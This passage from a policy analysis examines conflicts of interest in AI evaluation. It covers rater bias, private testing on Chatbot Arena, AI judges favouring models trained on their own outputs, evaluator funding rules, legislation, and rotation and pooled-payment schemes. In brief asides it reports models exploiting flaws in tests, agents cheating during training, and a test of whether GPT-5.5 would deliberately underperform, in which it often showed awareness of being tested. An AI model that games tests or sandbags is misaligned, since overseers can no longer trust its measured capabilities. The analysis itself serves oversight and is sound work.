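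About 19,000 people took part online. The tasks included deciding how much money to give a stranger, taking risks, and working with or without performance pay. Some participants received a weak hint that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, work or invest more than they normally would. Others read the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". The strong hint used the words "You will do us a favor if you" to request more, or less, than normal.

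De Quidt and colleagues report that weak hints shifted answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the shift could have been due to chance. Strong hints shifted answers by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, and by more than one standard deviation in the task where they had the largest effect. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.13 moves a participant in the middle past about 5% of the others, and a shift of 0.6 moves them past about 23%.

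For a labeller, a weak hint might be a line in the instructions saying the new model should be more helpful than the old one. A strong hint might be a message from the client's staff saying they really hope the new model wins. The experiment suggests that strong hints influence people much more than weak ones. But its participants lost nothing by ignoring the researchers, whereas labellers can lose pay or work, so they might respond even to weak hints.

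Hints are also more likely to change the result of a close comparison. In one task, performance pay made people work harder, and even the strong hints were too weak to explain that effect. Raters who want to please a client would similarly find it hard to make a much worse model win. They could more easily change the result when comparing two versions of the same model, a comparison developers often need.

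Gifts can influence online workers too. In *When 3+1 > 4*, Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016) hired people through the job site oDesk for a four-hour job and told them it was a one-off. The workers, who did not know they were in an experiment, typed out CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. One group accepted the job at $3 an hour and another at $4. A third accepted $3, then learned before starting that the budget was bigger than expected and they would get $4.

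The workers who got the unexpected rise correctly typed an average of 146 more words than those in either of the other groups, or about 20% more. They stayed ahead for all four hours. The workers who had accepted $4 from the start did no better than those on $3, although both rates were well above the $1.52 an hour typical of these workers' previous jobs. This fits the Munich result that gifts may have less effect when people expect them. But Gilchrist and colleagues analysed only 230 workers, and several earlier field experiments with students had found little or no effect from such gifts.

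A CAPTCHA has one right answer, so a worker could show gratitude to the employer only by working harder. A grateful rater comparing two chatbots could also work harder, which would improve the data, but could favour the client's model too. Neither Gilchrist and colleagues nor de Quidt and colleagues measured bias in AI labels, so their experiments don't show how large it would be. They do make it plausible, because the participants, like many labellers, worked online for people they had never met.

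### Companies that sell data and rank models

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Scale AI, for example, has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while publishing a leaderboard called SEAL. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an ICLR blog post by Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini, argues that such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini suggest that it should publicly disclose its financial ties. They also acknowledge that when tests are private, developers are less likely to have trained their models on the questions.

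A labelling company's rankings of AI models could be biased even if the company tries to be fair. If the same annotators write training data for one developer and later grade several developers' models, they may prefer the model trained on their data because its answers sound right to them.

Bansal and Maini simulated this situation with AI models in place of human annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 questions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. Both trained models then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which answers were better.

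| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini use these votes to calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. But both figures come from the same 93-vote difference, because every vote for one model is a vote the other didn't get. If the two trained models were equally good, Claude was biased and GPT-4o was not. If the model trained on Claude's answers was better, GPT-4o may have been the biased judge. The experiment shows only that the judges disagreed in the direction that self-bias would produce.

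The effect would probably be smaller among human annotators, because a hundred people have more varied tastes than one AI model answering a hundred times. A vendor that trains all its annotators on the same style guide might reduce that variety.

A developer can also own part of the company that ranks its models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. News organisations soon reported that Google and OpenAI were taking their work elsewhere. The main concern was apparently secrecy, since a developer's instructions to labellers reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, so their leaving is not evidence that Scale's rankings favoured Meta. It does show how quickly a vendor can lose large clients, which gives any vendor that also ranks models a strong reason not to upset them.

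### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models using votes from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, giving models more credit for beating strong opponents. The visitors have no client to please, but the site's operators deal regularly with developers and decide which models to show, how often, and which scores to publish.

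*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release, and that the other versions' scores remained unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

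Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical versions, and chance variation in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, while a competitor that tests only one version will get an accurate score on average.

The two sides disagree about the size of this advantage on the real site. Singh and colleagues' simulation does not settle the question, because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In its published reply, Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the versions' scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new visitors vote on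 the released model.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that this difference was within the margin of error. But that does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences.

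New votes can correct for luck, but not for a model that the developer has tailored to the site's visitors. In April 2025 the operators said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena regards private testing as useful because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality, but less so if visitors reward charm or length. Willison adds that the public could have used the unpublished scores to judge how well a developer was doing at building useful models.

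Testing more versions also gives a developer more of the site's conversations, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received about 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the result does not show how much the model would gain among human voters.

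Singh and colleagues say Arena gave a few preferred developers a privilege that others did not know about. Arena says that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may use it, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, although several of these were probably part of Singh and colleagues' own experiments.

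The critics also have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. Several work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. This is a reason to check their work, particularly the simulation, but it does not make their count of Meta's private tests wrong.

Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the site's problems may have developed gradually, as it made successive concessions to large developers. Moore and colleagues describe a similar gradual process among auditors. A simpler explanation also involves dependence. A leaderboard without the best-known models would attract few visitors, so the operators had good reason to accommodate the companies that make them.

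In September, LMArena (2025) published rules that let every developer test multiple versions of a model before release, if the system has capacity. The site shares the results privately, and marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. The new rules include neither, so the public still can't see how many versions a developer tested before choosing one to release.

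### AI judges that favour their relatives

Developers often use AI models to grade answers because the models are faster and cheaper than human raters. An AI judge does not depend on clients for pay or contracts, so it does not face the pressures that make labellers defer to them. It can still be biased towards models that learned from it or from a similar model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested for this bias using three large models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, producing three "students". They had the large models compare the students' answers to two standard sets of questions and judge which were better.

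Their preference leakage score measures how much better a student model does when judged by its own teacher than by the rival student's teacher. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives the same student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average (10 points out of 50). The researchers calculate the same percentage for Gemini's student and average the two.

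The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama may judge similarly, or most of the bias in the other pairs may have come from Gemini. As in Bansal and Maini's simulation, a comparison between two judges can't show how much of the bias came from each.

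The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| The judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Were the same model | 23.6% |
| Were teacher and student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Belonged to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Belonged to the same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

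In the second row, the judge graded a model trained on data that the judge's own student had written. The bias was nearly as large as for a direct student.

This bias comes from lineage rather than reciprocity, since the student has done nothing for the judge and can do nothing for it later. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing, or worse. The answers did carry traces of their origin, because a simple text classifier could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding the students' names would therefore not be enough to remove the bias, because much of it comes from the way they write.

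Human evaluators who share an outlook are the closest equivalent to AI judges that are closely related models. Replacing an AI judge with a closely related model would help as little as replacing a human evaluator with someone from the same circle.

A judge that prefers its student's answers may occasionally be right, so Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. Judged against human preferences, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student more often than it wrongly favoured the other model, and the two error rates differed by about 18 percentage points. Changing GPT-4's instructions did not help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to about 7 points.

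The three main judges in these experiments date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. Using a judge from an unrelated model family should reduce the bias, but such a judge may be hard to identify because most developers do not disclose their training data.

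## Independence rules for AI evaluators: disclosure, recusal and limits on payment

Some evaluators now have written rules on what they may own, accept from developers and publish. Researchers have proposed stricter rules, and lawmakers in the United States have begun to require independent evaluations. Most of these rules concern money, and few deal with access, friendship or the hope of a job.

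### What an evaluator may own

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money if a critical report drives customers away. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a recusal rule that removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from Apollo's evaluation of that developer. The published rule does not cover shares in a competitor, so someone who owned shares in OpenAI could still evaluate Anthropic and might gain from a harsh report.

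The rule also sets no minimum financial interest. Anyone with a pension in an index fund probably owns a little of Microsoft and of Google's parent company, and excluding all of them would leave almost nobody eligible. A former employee of a private developer may have a much larger stake and be unable to sell it quickly.

Financial auditing has more detailed independence rules. Charnock and colleagues note that American regulations define which financial, employment and business relationships mean an auditor is not independent. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, an audit firm must describe in writing any relationship that people might reasonably think affects its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects and confirm that it is independent.

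Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of AI auditors' financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. The cooling-off period makes sense for new auditors because someone who has just left a developer may still have friends there and may have helped build the safeguards being tested.

Charnock and colleagues discuss a cooling-off period during which an evaluator could not work for the developer they assessed or its competitors. This could rule out nearly every frontier developer for a time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it would make evaluators harder to recruit. It might also remove a useful incentive, since Kempf found that credit analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved.

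### What an evaluator may accept

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers. Apollo generally asks them to pay a fair market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries, at least until other funding sources are ready. It refuses pay that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule on grants and investments became more important about two months later, when Apollo announced its move to for-profit status.

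A ban on results-based pay stops a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a financial reason to write one. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for every evaluation, whatever the result, but is 20 percentage points more likely to rehire the evaluator after a favourable report. A favourable report then adds $40,000 to the evaluator's expected fees, although neither contract links pay to the findings.

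METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of AI policy news. But both accept free use of models, which AVERI gets from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

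Whether free use of a model counts as a gift depends on what the evaluator uses it for. An evaluator has to run a developer's model to test it, so it would make little sense for the evaluator to pay for that use. But METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to fund itself. A rule could allow free use for testing the donor's own models and require evaluators to pay for any other use. This would probably be much less of a burden on METR and AVERI than giving up access altogether.

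According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it has other business ties to Anthropic. But "significant" is open to argument, since it could refer to the whole firm's income or to that of the team doing the work.

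Evaluators who charge fees can reply that only organisations with generous donors can refuse them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. If every evaluator refused fees and donations fell short, there would be fewer evaluations, and developers would do more of the checking themselves. This is a good reason to find another source of money, but the factory audits suggest that fees from the developer would do some harm.

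### What an evaluator may publish

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still agree to terms that limit what the public learns. AVERI took no payment for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in the summer of 2026, but it reported its results to Google confidentially and published no safety score. AVERI had a reasonable excuse, since the project was mainly a demonstration of a testing method, but customers could not learn from it whether the model was safe.

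Rules about payment would not have changed the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. MINT Lab reports that the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. This mattered because OpenAI's own account, published the same day, said that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible.

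Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would help. A developer would have to give an evaluator any information it asked for or a specific reason for refusing. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the developer would publish a response explaining which recommendations it rejected and why.

They also recommend a contractual promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and protection for any legal right to report wrongdoing. Fear of a lawsuit, like hope of another contract, can lead an evaluator to soften a finding.

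Apollo's publishing rules give every new project the highest level of secrecy and require a case for relaxing it, because some findings could help people misuse AI. The reason is sensible, but the secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. If Apollo withholds an alarming result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether publishing it would have been dangerous or merely awkward for a client.

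OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report what claim a test supports, which system they tested, how much computing effort they used and how they checked for misleading results. The playbook contains no rules on payment, conflicts of interest or independence.

Requiring evaluators to explain each choice can limit bias, because it leaves them less room to be lenient unnoticed. In one of OpenAI's examples, METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. A reader who sees both numbers and the reason for the difference can judge the decision to discount those successes without knowing about the personal relationships of METR's staff.

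In another example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was taking a test. Apollo reported both results, though an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have reported only the first.

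### Which ties the rules reach

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, addresses access more directly than the rules on payment do. METR, which contributed to it, describes it as a standard for evaluation methodology. AEF-1 sets an expectation that testing will often take 20 business days or more, which gives an evaluator grounds to object when a developer offers only four.

Rules can also cover friendship. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has required staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships that could bias their work and to update it every year. They must disclose family members, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers and professional mentors where there may be an overlap with their grants. An evaluation organisation could adopt these rules with few changes.

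The table shows how the provisions described here apply to the five ties. A dash means that none of them reaches that tie.

| Source of the rule | Money | Access | Career prospects | Friendship | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Allows fees, but not results-based pay or separate grants and investments | – | – | – | – |
| METR | Refuses company money, accepts free tokens | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | – |
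| AVERI | Refuses cash, accepts free model use | – | – | – | – |
| AEF-1 | – | Time for testing | – | – | – |
| Evaluators' open letter | No other significant business with the developer | – | – | – | – |
| Brundage and colleagues | Mandatory disclosure | Standard terms of engagement | Cooling-off in both directions | – | – |
| Charnock and colleagues | No significant commercial ties or results-based pay | Agreed access rights, with reasons for refusals | Cooling-off that can include competitors | Disclosure and rotation | – |
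| OpenAI's guidance | – | – | – | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy, for grants | Disclosure | – | Disclosure of previous employers and mentors | Disclosure | – |

METR's entries reflect its promise to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, as it has disclosed access and friendships.

None of the rules in the table addresses shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues propose one that might, under which lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need regulation and which systems need an independent check. Evaluators who worry mainly about bioweapons would then have to examine a hiring tool if the law required it. But lawmakers can share the evaluators' outlook too. Kalkar and colleagues criticize existing and proposed measures for focusing on the most advanced developers and on catastrophic risks.

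### What the law requires

Most of the legal measures in the next table come from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation. Several of these measures contain the term "independent verification organisation", a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Charnock and colleagues quote the Illinois and European wording.

| Measure | Status | Provision on independence |
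|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | Large developers must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Organisations seeking state designation must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
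| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | The state may choose up to five verification organisations for a pilot |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Applies to developers that sign it | Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Organisations could obtain a voluntary licence by showing independence from the AI industry |
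| FRONTIER AI Act (US Congress) | Introduced in July 2026, still a proposal | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Developers commit to independent external auditors |

The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a summary of each audit. Unlike under voluntary evaluation, these developers can't avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators. But the developer hires the auditor, so unless further rules restrict its choice, it could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit audits, and false reports were common while the plants chose their own auditors.

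An "audit of compliance" is also narrower than a judgement about safety. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had met the law's requirements while privately thinking its models were dangerous.

California took almost the opposite approach. SB 813 lets a state agency decide which organisations are independent enough to receive a designation, which they must have by 2028 to operate as independent verification organisations. But it does not require developers to use one. A law combining both approaches would be stronger than either, because developers would need an audit and the state would decide who was fit to perform it.

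The European code required independent evaluators before officials had settled what independence involves. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. Until officials define independence in detail, a developer and its critics can both claim that the code supports them when they disagree about, for example, whether an evaluator that accepts fees but no shares is independent.

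Ohio's proposal raises the same difficulty but is stricter, because it would require independence from the AI industry, which is harder to achieve than independence from one developer. Read literally, this requirement could exclude an evaluator that charges any AI company for its work, which would rule out Apollo but perhaps not METR.

The FRONTIER AI Act would bring the most frequent checks, with two assessments a year. These would catch problems sooner than Illinois's annual audit, but would also give evaluators twice as many chances of repeat business. Who selects and pays the evaluators would largely determine whether this makes them more lenient. The White House accord is weaker than any of the statutes because it is voluntary, and a developer that breaks it risks only its reputation.

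### Whether disclosure helps

Many of the rules rely on disclosure, but disclosure did little to stop favouritism in the Munich gift experiment. Similarly, having to declare a friendship may not change what an evaluator writes in a report.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it is mainly meant to inform readers rather than to change how evaluators behave, and that the Munich clients could not act on what they learned. The public knows that METR left some unflattering claims out of its report on four developers only because METR disclosed this.

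That reply is persuasive, but readers still need to know how far to discount a report. If they learn only that two evaluators have friends at the developer, they can't tell whether those evaluators softened one sentence or ignored a serious flaw. Some will dismiss an accurate report or trust a biased one. METR's account of what it omitted was more useful than a list of friendships would have been, because the account described an effect on the report.

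Disclosure can also be more useful before an evaluation begins than in the published report. The rules for financial auditors require a written account of relationships before the engagement starts, when it is still possible to choose someone else. Early disclosure can also be private, which matters when the relationship is with a romantic partner or friend. An evaluation organisation could ask staff for a confidential list, decide who should stand aside, and publish only the number of recusals and the reasons.

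Someone would still have to define "close friend". If evaluators share offices and social circles with developers' staff, most of them might have to list somebody at every developer. The lists would then be little help in choosing between evaluators.

### How far bans would shrink the pool

Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary expertise. They prefer disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to the risk. This is the strongest defence of the milder rules, but how many experts would be lost depends on how much the exclusions overlap.

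Suppose 60 people can competently run a certain kind of test. Of these, 18 own shares in the developer, 15 recently left its staff and 24 have close friends there. Excluding all three groups would leave only three evaluators if the groups didn't overlap, but 36 if everyone in the first two groups also had close friends there.

These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, because former employees are the people most likely to own shares and have friends at the company. Strict rules might therefore exclude fewer people than critics fear. They would still exclude people who know the developer's systems unusually well, and losing 24 such people could harm evaluations more than losing 24 others.

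Evaluation organisations can reduce that loss by limiting what a conflicted person does. A former employee could explain how a monitoring system works and suggest ways to attack it, while a colleague without ties decides how serious the results are. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that co-workers outside the developer periodically review embedded evaluators' findings. The reviewers would need access to the evidence, which METR staff outside the embedded team currently cannot see under Anthropic's secrecy rules.

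Bans on shares and fees are easier to defend than bans on past employment, because they exclude far less expertise. A person can give up shares once they are able to sell them, but cannot undo five years at OpenAI. An organisation can stop taking fees and keep its skilled staff if somebody else pays them.

### Who enforces the rules

Evaluators mostly enforce their own policies. If Apollo let someone with a financial interest work on an evaluation, or METR failed to disclose a friendship, outsiders would probably learn about it only from a leak. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to supervise AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

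In the repeated game described earlier, a lenient evaluator gained a favour worth 10 in each round and lost 4 through conscience and the risk of exposure. Suppose accreditation is worth 200 to the evaluator, and a lenient report brings a 5% chance of losing it. This adds an expected loss of 10, bringing the total to 14, so the evaluator now loses more from leniency than the favour is worth.

A lenient report would be much harder for the supervisor to recognise than undisclosed shares. Share registers and bank records can prove that an evaluator broke a rule on ownership or payment, but no record proves that it should have written "serious" instead of "notable", or run a test for another week. An evaluator could therefore follow every disclosure and payment rule and still be lenient where the findings depend on judgement, with little risk to its accreditation unless someone else rechecks the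 work.

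## Pooled payment, random assignment, rotation and blinding in AI work

Most independence rules for AI evaluators still let developers choose their own evaluators. Some proposals would remove that choice, usually by assigning evaluators randomly or in rotation and paying them from a pooled fund. All the companies being evaluated pay into the fund, and a body they do not control distributes the money. Labelling companies can also blind their raters by not telling them whose model they are judging.

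### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme of this kind. An oversight body, which could be a public agency or a nonprofit, first approves evaluators for particular kinds of work. The scheme then runs as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how much a company's models change and how hard they are to assess.
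2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the oversight body but has separate governance, in which neither developers nor evaluators have a role.
3. An allocation committee oversees the assignments. Its members serve fixed terms, declare their conflicts of interest and stand aside when they have one.
4. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting an evaluation plan, which states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, and compares prices only among the rest.
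5. If several evaluators qualify, published rules decide between them by rotation or competition. The developer can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment. Certified staff must have done the work and followed the plan. Pay does not depend on a favourable result or rise with the number of failures found.

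The administrator doesn't need to see the findings, so it has little opportunity to reward a convenient one.

Compulsory fees have precedents. American public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid towards the US government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues contrast these with the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove content. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

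The fees need not be large relative to a developer's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AI audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million per audit, auditing four developers twice a year would cost $8 million. Paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the work would bring the total to $9.6 million, or $2.4 million per developer. That is about 0.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law.

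Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurers would therefore want accurate evaluations, though they may care little about harm that their policies do not cover. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### What the scheme lacks compared with Gujarat

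Kalkar and colleagues' scheme resembles the one that economists tested in Gujarat, but differs from it in several ways.

| Feature | Gujarat trial | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of payment | Central fund | Central fund |
| Choice of checker | Random | Rotation or competition among qualified bidders |
| Price | Flat fee | Set through bids |
| Second check | Another team repeated a random 20% of readings | The oversight body reviews some evaluations, partly chosen at random |
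| Pay for accuracy | Yes, from the second year | No |

The most serious gap is in the second check. The oversight body would review the quality of evaluators' work, much as American inspectors review financial audits, and could order a new analysis at the evaluator's expense. But the rules on funding and oversight set no minimum share of evaluations to review and do not require routine repeat tests. The administrator releases the fund's reserve for repeating work when there is documented evidence of a risk or problem, and a report that is slightly too mild might never produce such evidence. Repeating a fixed share of tests, chosen at random after the evaluator has submitted its report, would remove this weakness.

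A committee that compares bids may also develop favourites. It could instead reject inadequate bids and draw lots among the rest, which would keep the quality check but leave less room for favouritism. A flat fee would stop evaluators from cutting back their testing to offer a lower price.

The scheme's ban on extra pay for finding more failures is sensible, because such pay would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. The ban would rule out a bonus for each confirmed flaw, but not an accuracy bonus like the one used in Gujarat.

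Because of these differences, the Gujarat results are not a forecast of how the scheme would perform. The scheme also includes a way to settle disputes over access, which the trial did not need because a pollution auditor can measure a chimney without asking its owner for a special version of it.

### A rotation schedule for six evaluators

Suppose six evaluators, A to F, are qualified to assess four developers, each of which needs an assessment every six months. In a simple rotation, each developer moves to the next evaluator in alphabetical order every round.

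| Round | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Developer 4 | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E, F |
| 2 | B | C | D | E | F, A |
| 3 | C | D | E | F | A, B |
| 4 | D | E | F | A | B, C |
| 5 | E | F | A | B | C, D |
| 6 | F | A | B | C | D, E |

The schedule repeats every six rounds. Each evaluator works in four of the six and is assigned to each developer once every three years. Drawing lots every round would produce the same average, but in about half of all rounds at least one developer would get the same evaluator as in the previous round.

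The schedule's weakness is that everyone can predict it. In round 1, developer 1 knows that E will arrive in two years, so it has time to befriend E's staff. A compromise is to draw lots each round but exclude any evaluator that has assessed that developer in the previous three rounds. Six evaluators are always enough to fill such a draw, and the result can stay secret until shortly before the work starts.

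Six is still a small pool. With the invented numbers from the repeated game, an evaluator following the schedule in the table would value later favours from the same developer at 6.8, more than the 4 it loses by being lenient. Back-checks, which repeat some of the evaluator's work, would help by raising the risk of exposure. Leniency stops being worthwhile once the expected loss from it exceeds about 5.3, compared with 9 under a permanent pairing. Rotation and back-checks therefore work better together, because a lower risk of exposure is enough to deter an evaluator who rarely meets the developer.

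The drawback of rotation is that evaluators lose their knowledge of the developer. An evaluator returning to a developer has been away for two and a half years, and most of the models it knew will have been replaced. Suppose a new team spends three weeks of a ten-week assessment learning the developer's tools, while a team that was there last time needs only one. Changing teams every round then takes two of the ten weeks away from testing. Good records can shorten the learning, but a new team still has to earn the trust of the developer's staff.

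Overlapping terms would reduce the testing time lost to rotation. When B takes over at developer 1 in round 2, a few of A's staff could stay for one more round. If this cut B's learning time from three weeks to two, it would recover half of the lost time. B should still lead the work and retest some of what A examined.

Overlap also doubles the time each pair spends together, from one round in six to two in six. In round 2, B, C and D would each have staff at two developers, which would worry companies that want exclusive evaluators to protect their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. Members of these teams can see confidential material but take no part in decisions it could compromise.

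Mixed teams are another way to preserve knowledge. A specialist could stay at one developer for years and explain its systems to successive evaluators, who would choose the tests and write the findings. The evaluators would have to make sure the specialist did not also decide what they looked at.

Either arrangement may need more staff than the field has. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They estimated that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and its later placement at OpenAI uses six people. An organisation of Apollo's size would struggle to work at two developers at once.

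### Separating negotiation from judgement

Evaluation organisations can also divide the work so that the people who negotiate with a developer do not judge its models. One group would request access, chase late answers and argue about redactions, and another would grade the transcripts and write the findings. If a developer's engineer stays late to fix an evaluator's login, the grateful evaluator would not be the one deciding how serious a flaw is.

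The writers would still know that their employer wants to be invited back, so it might be better to move the negotiations outside the organisation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that government AI institutes could negotiate access on evaluators' behalf. This would also let governments see what developers ask evaluators to sign. But an institute that tests models by invitation needs the developers' goodwill too, so it may not bargain very hard.

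Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with legal authority decide what information the evaluator gets. The evaluator would say what it needed, the developer could propose an alternative, and the arbitrator would choose between them. If the evidence still fell short, the evaluator could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer could withhold information and still get a clean report.

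When the two jobs are separated, the people writing the findings may miss details that come up in conversation. One compromise is to let the writers question engineers in recorded sessions about how things work, but leave access, redactions and future projects to their colleagues.

### Plans fixed before testing

An evaluator has less room to be lenient if it must write down in advance what it will test and what would count as a failure. Suppose each run of a test has a 40% chance of producing an alarming result. An evaluator who reruns the test after each alarming result, up to twice, and reports only the last run will report an alarm about 6% of the time. A plan that requires the evaluator to report every run prevents this.

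Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plans before testing, justify any changes, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. Brundage and colleagues support fixed plans but say that loosely structured probing is still essential for finding new kinds of failure.

Payment by milestone could discourage that probing. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, evaluators get paid for following their plans, and the oversight body reviews any change to the scope or budget. An evaluator who notices something odd in the last week might decide that investigating it isn't worth the paperwork. To avoid this, a plan could set aside perhaps a quarter of the time for tests that evaluators think of during the work.

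Developers could also register plans for their own safety tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments might require this, partly to learn which tests companies are running. Regulators could then ask about any planned test whose results never appeared.

### Second teams that re-score a sample

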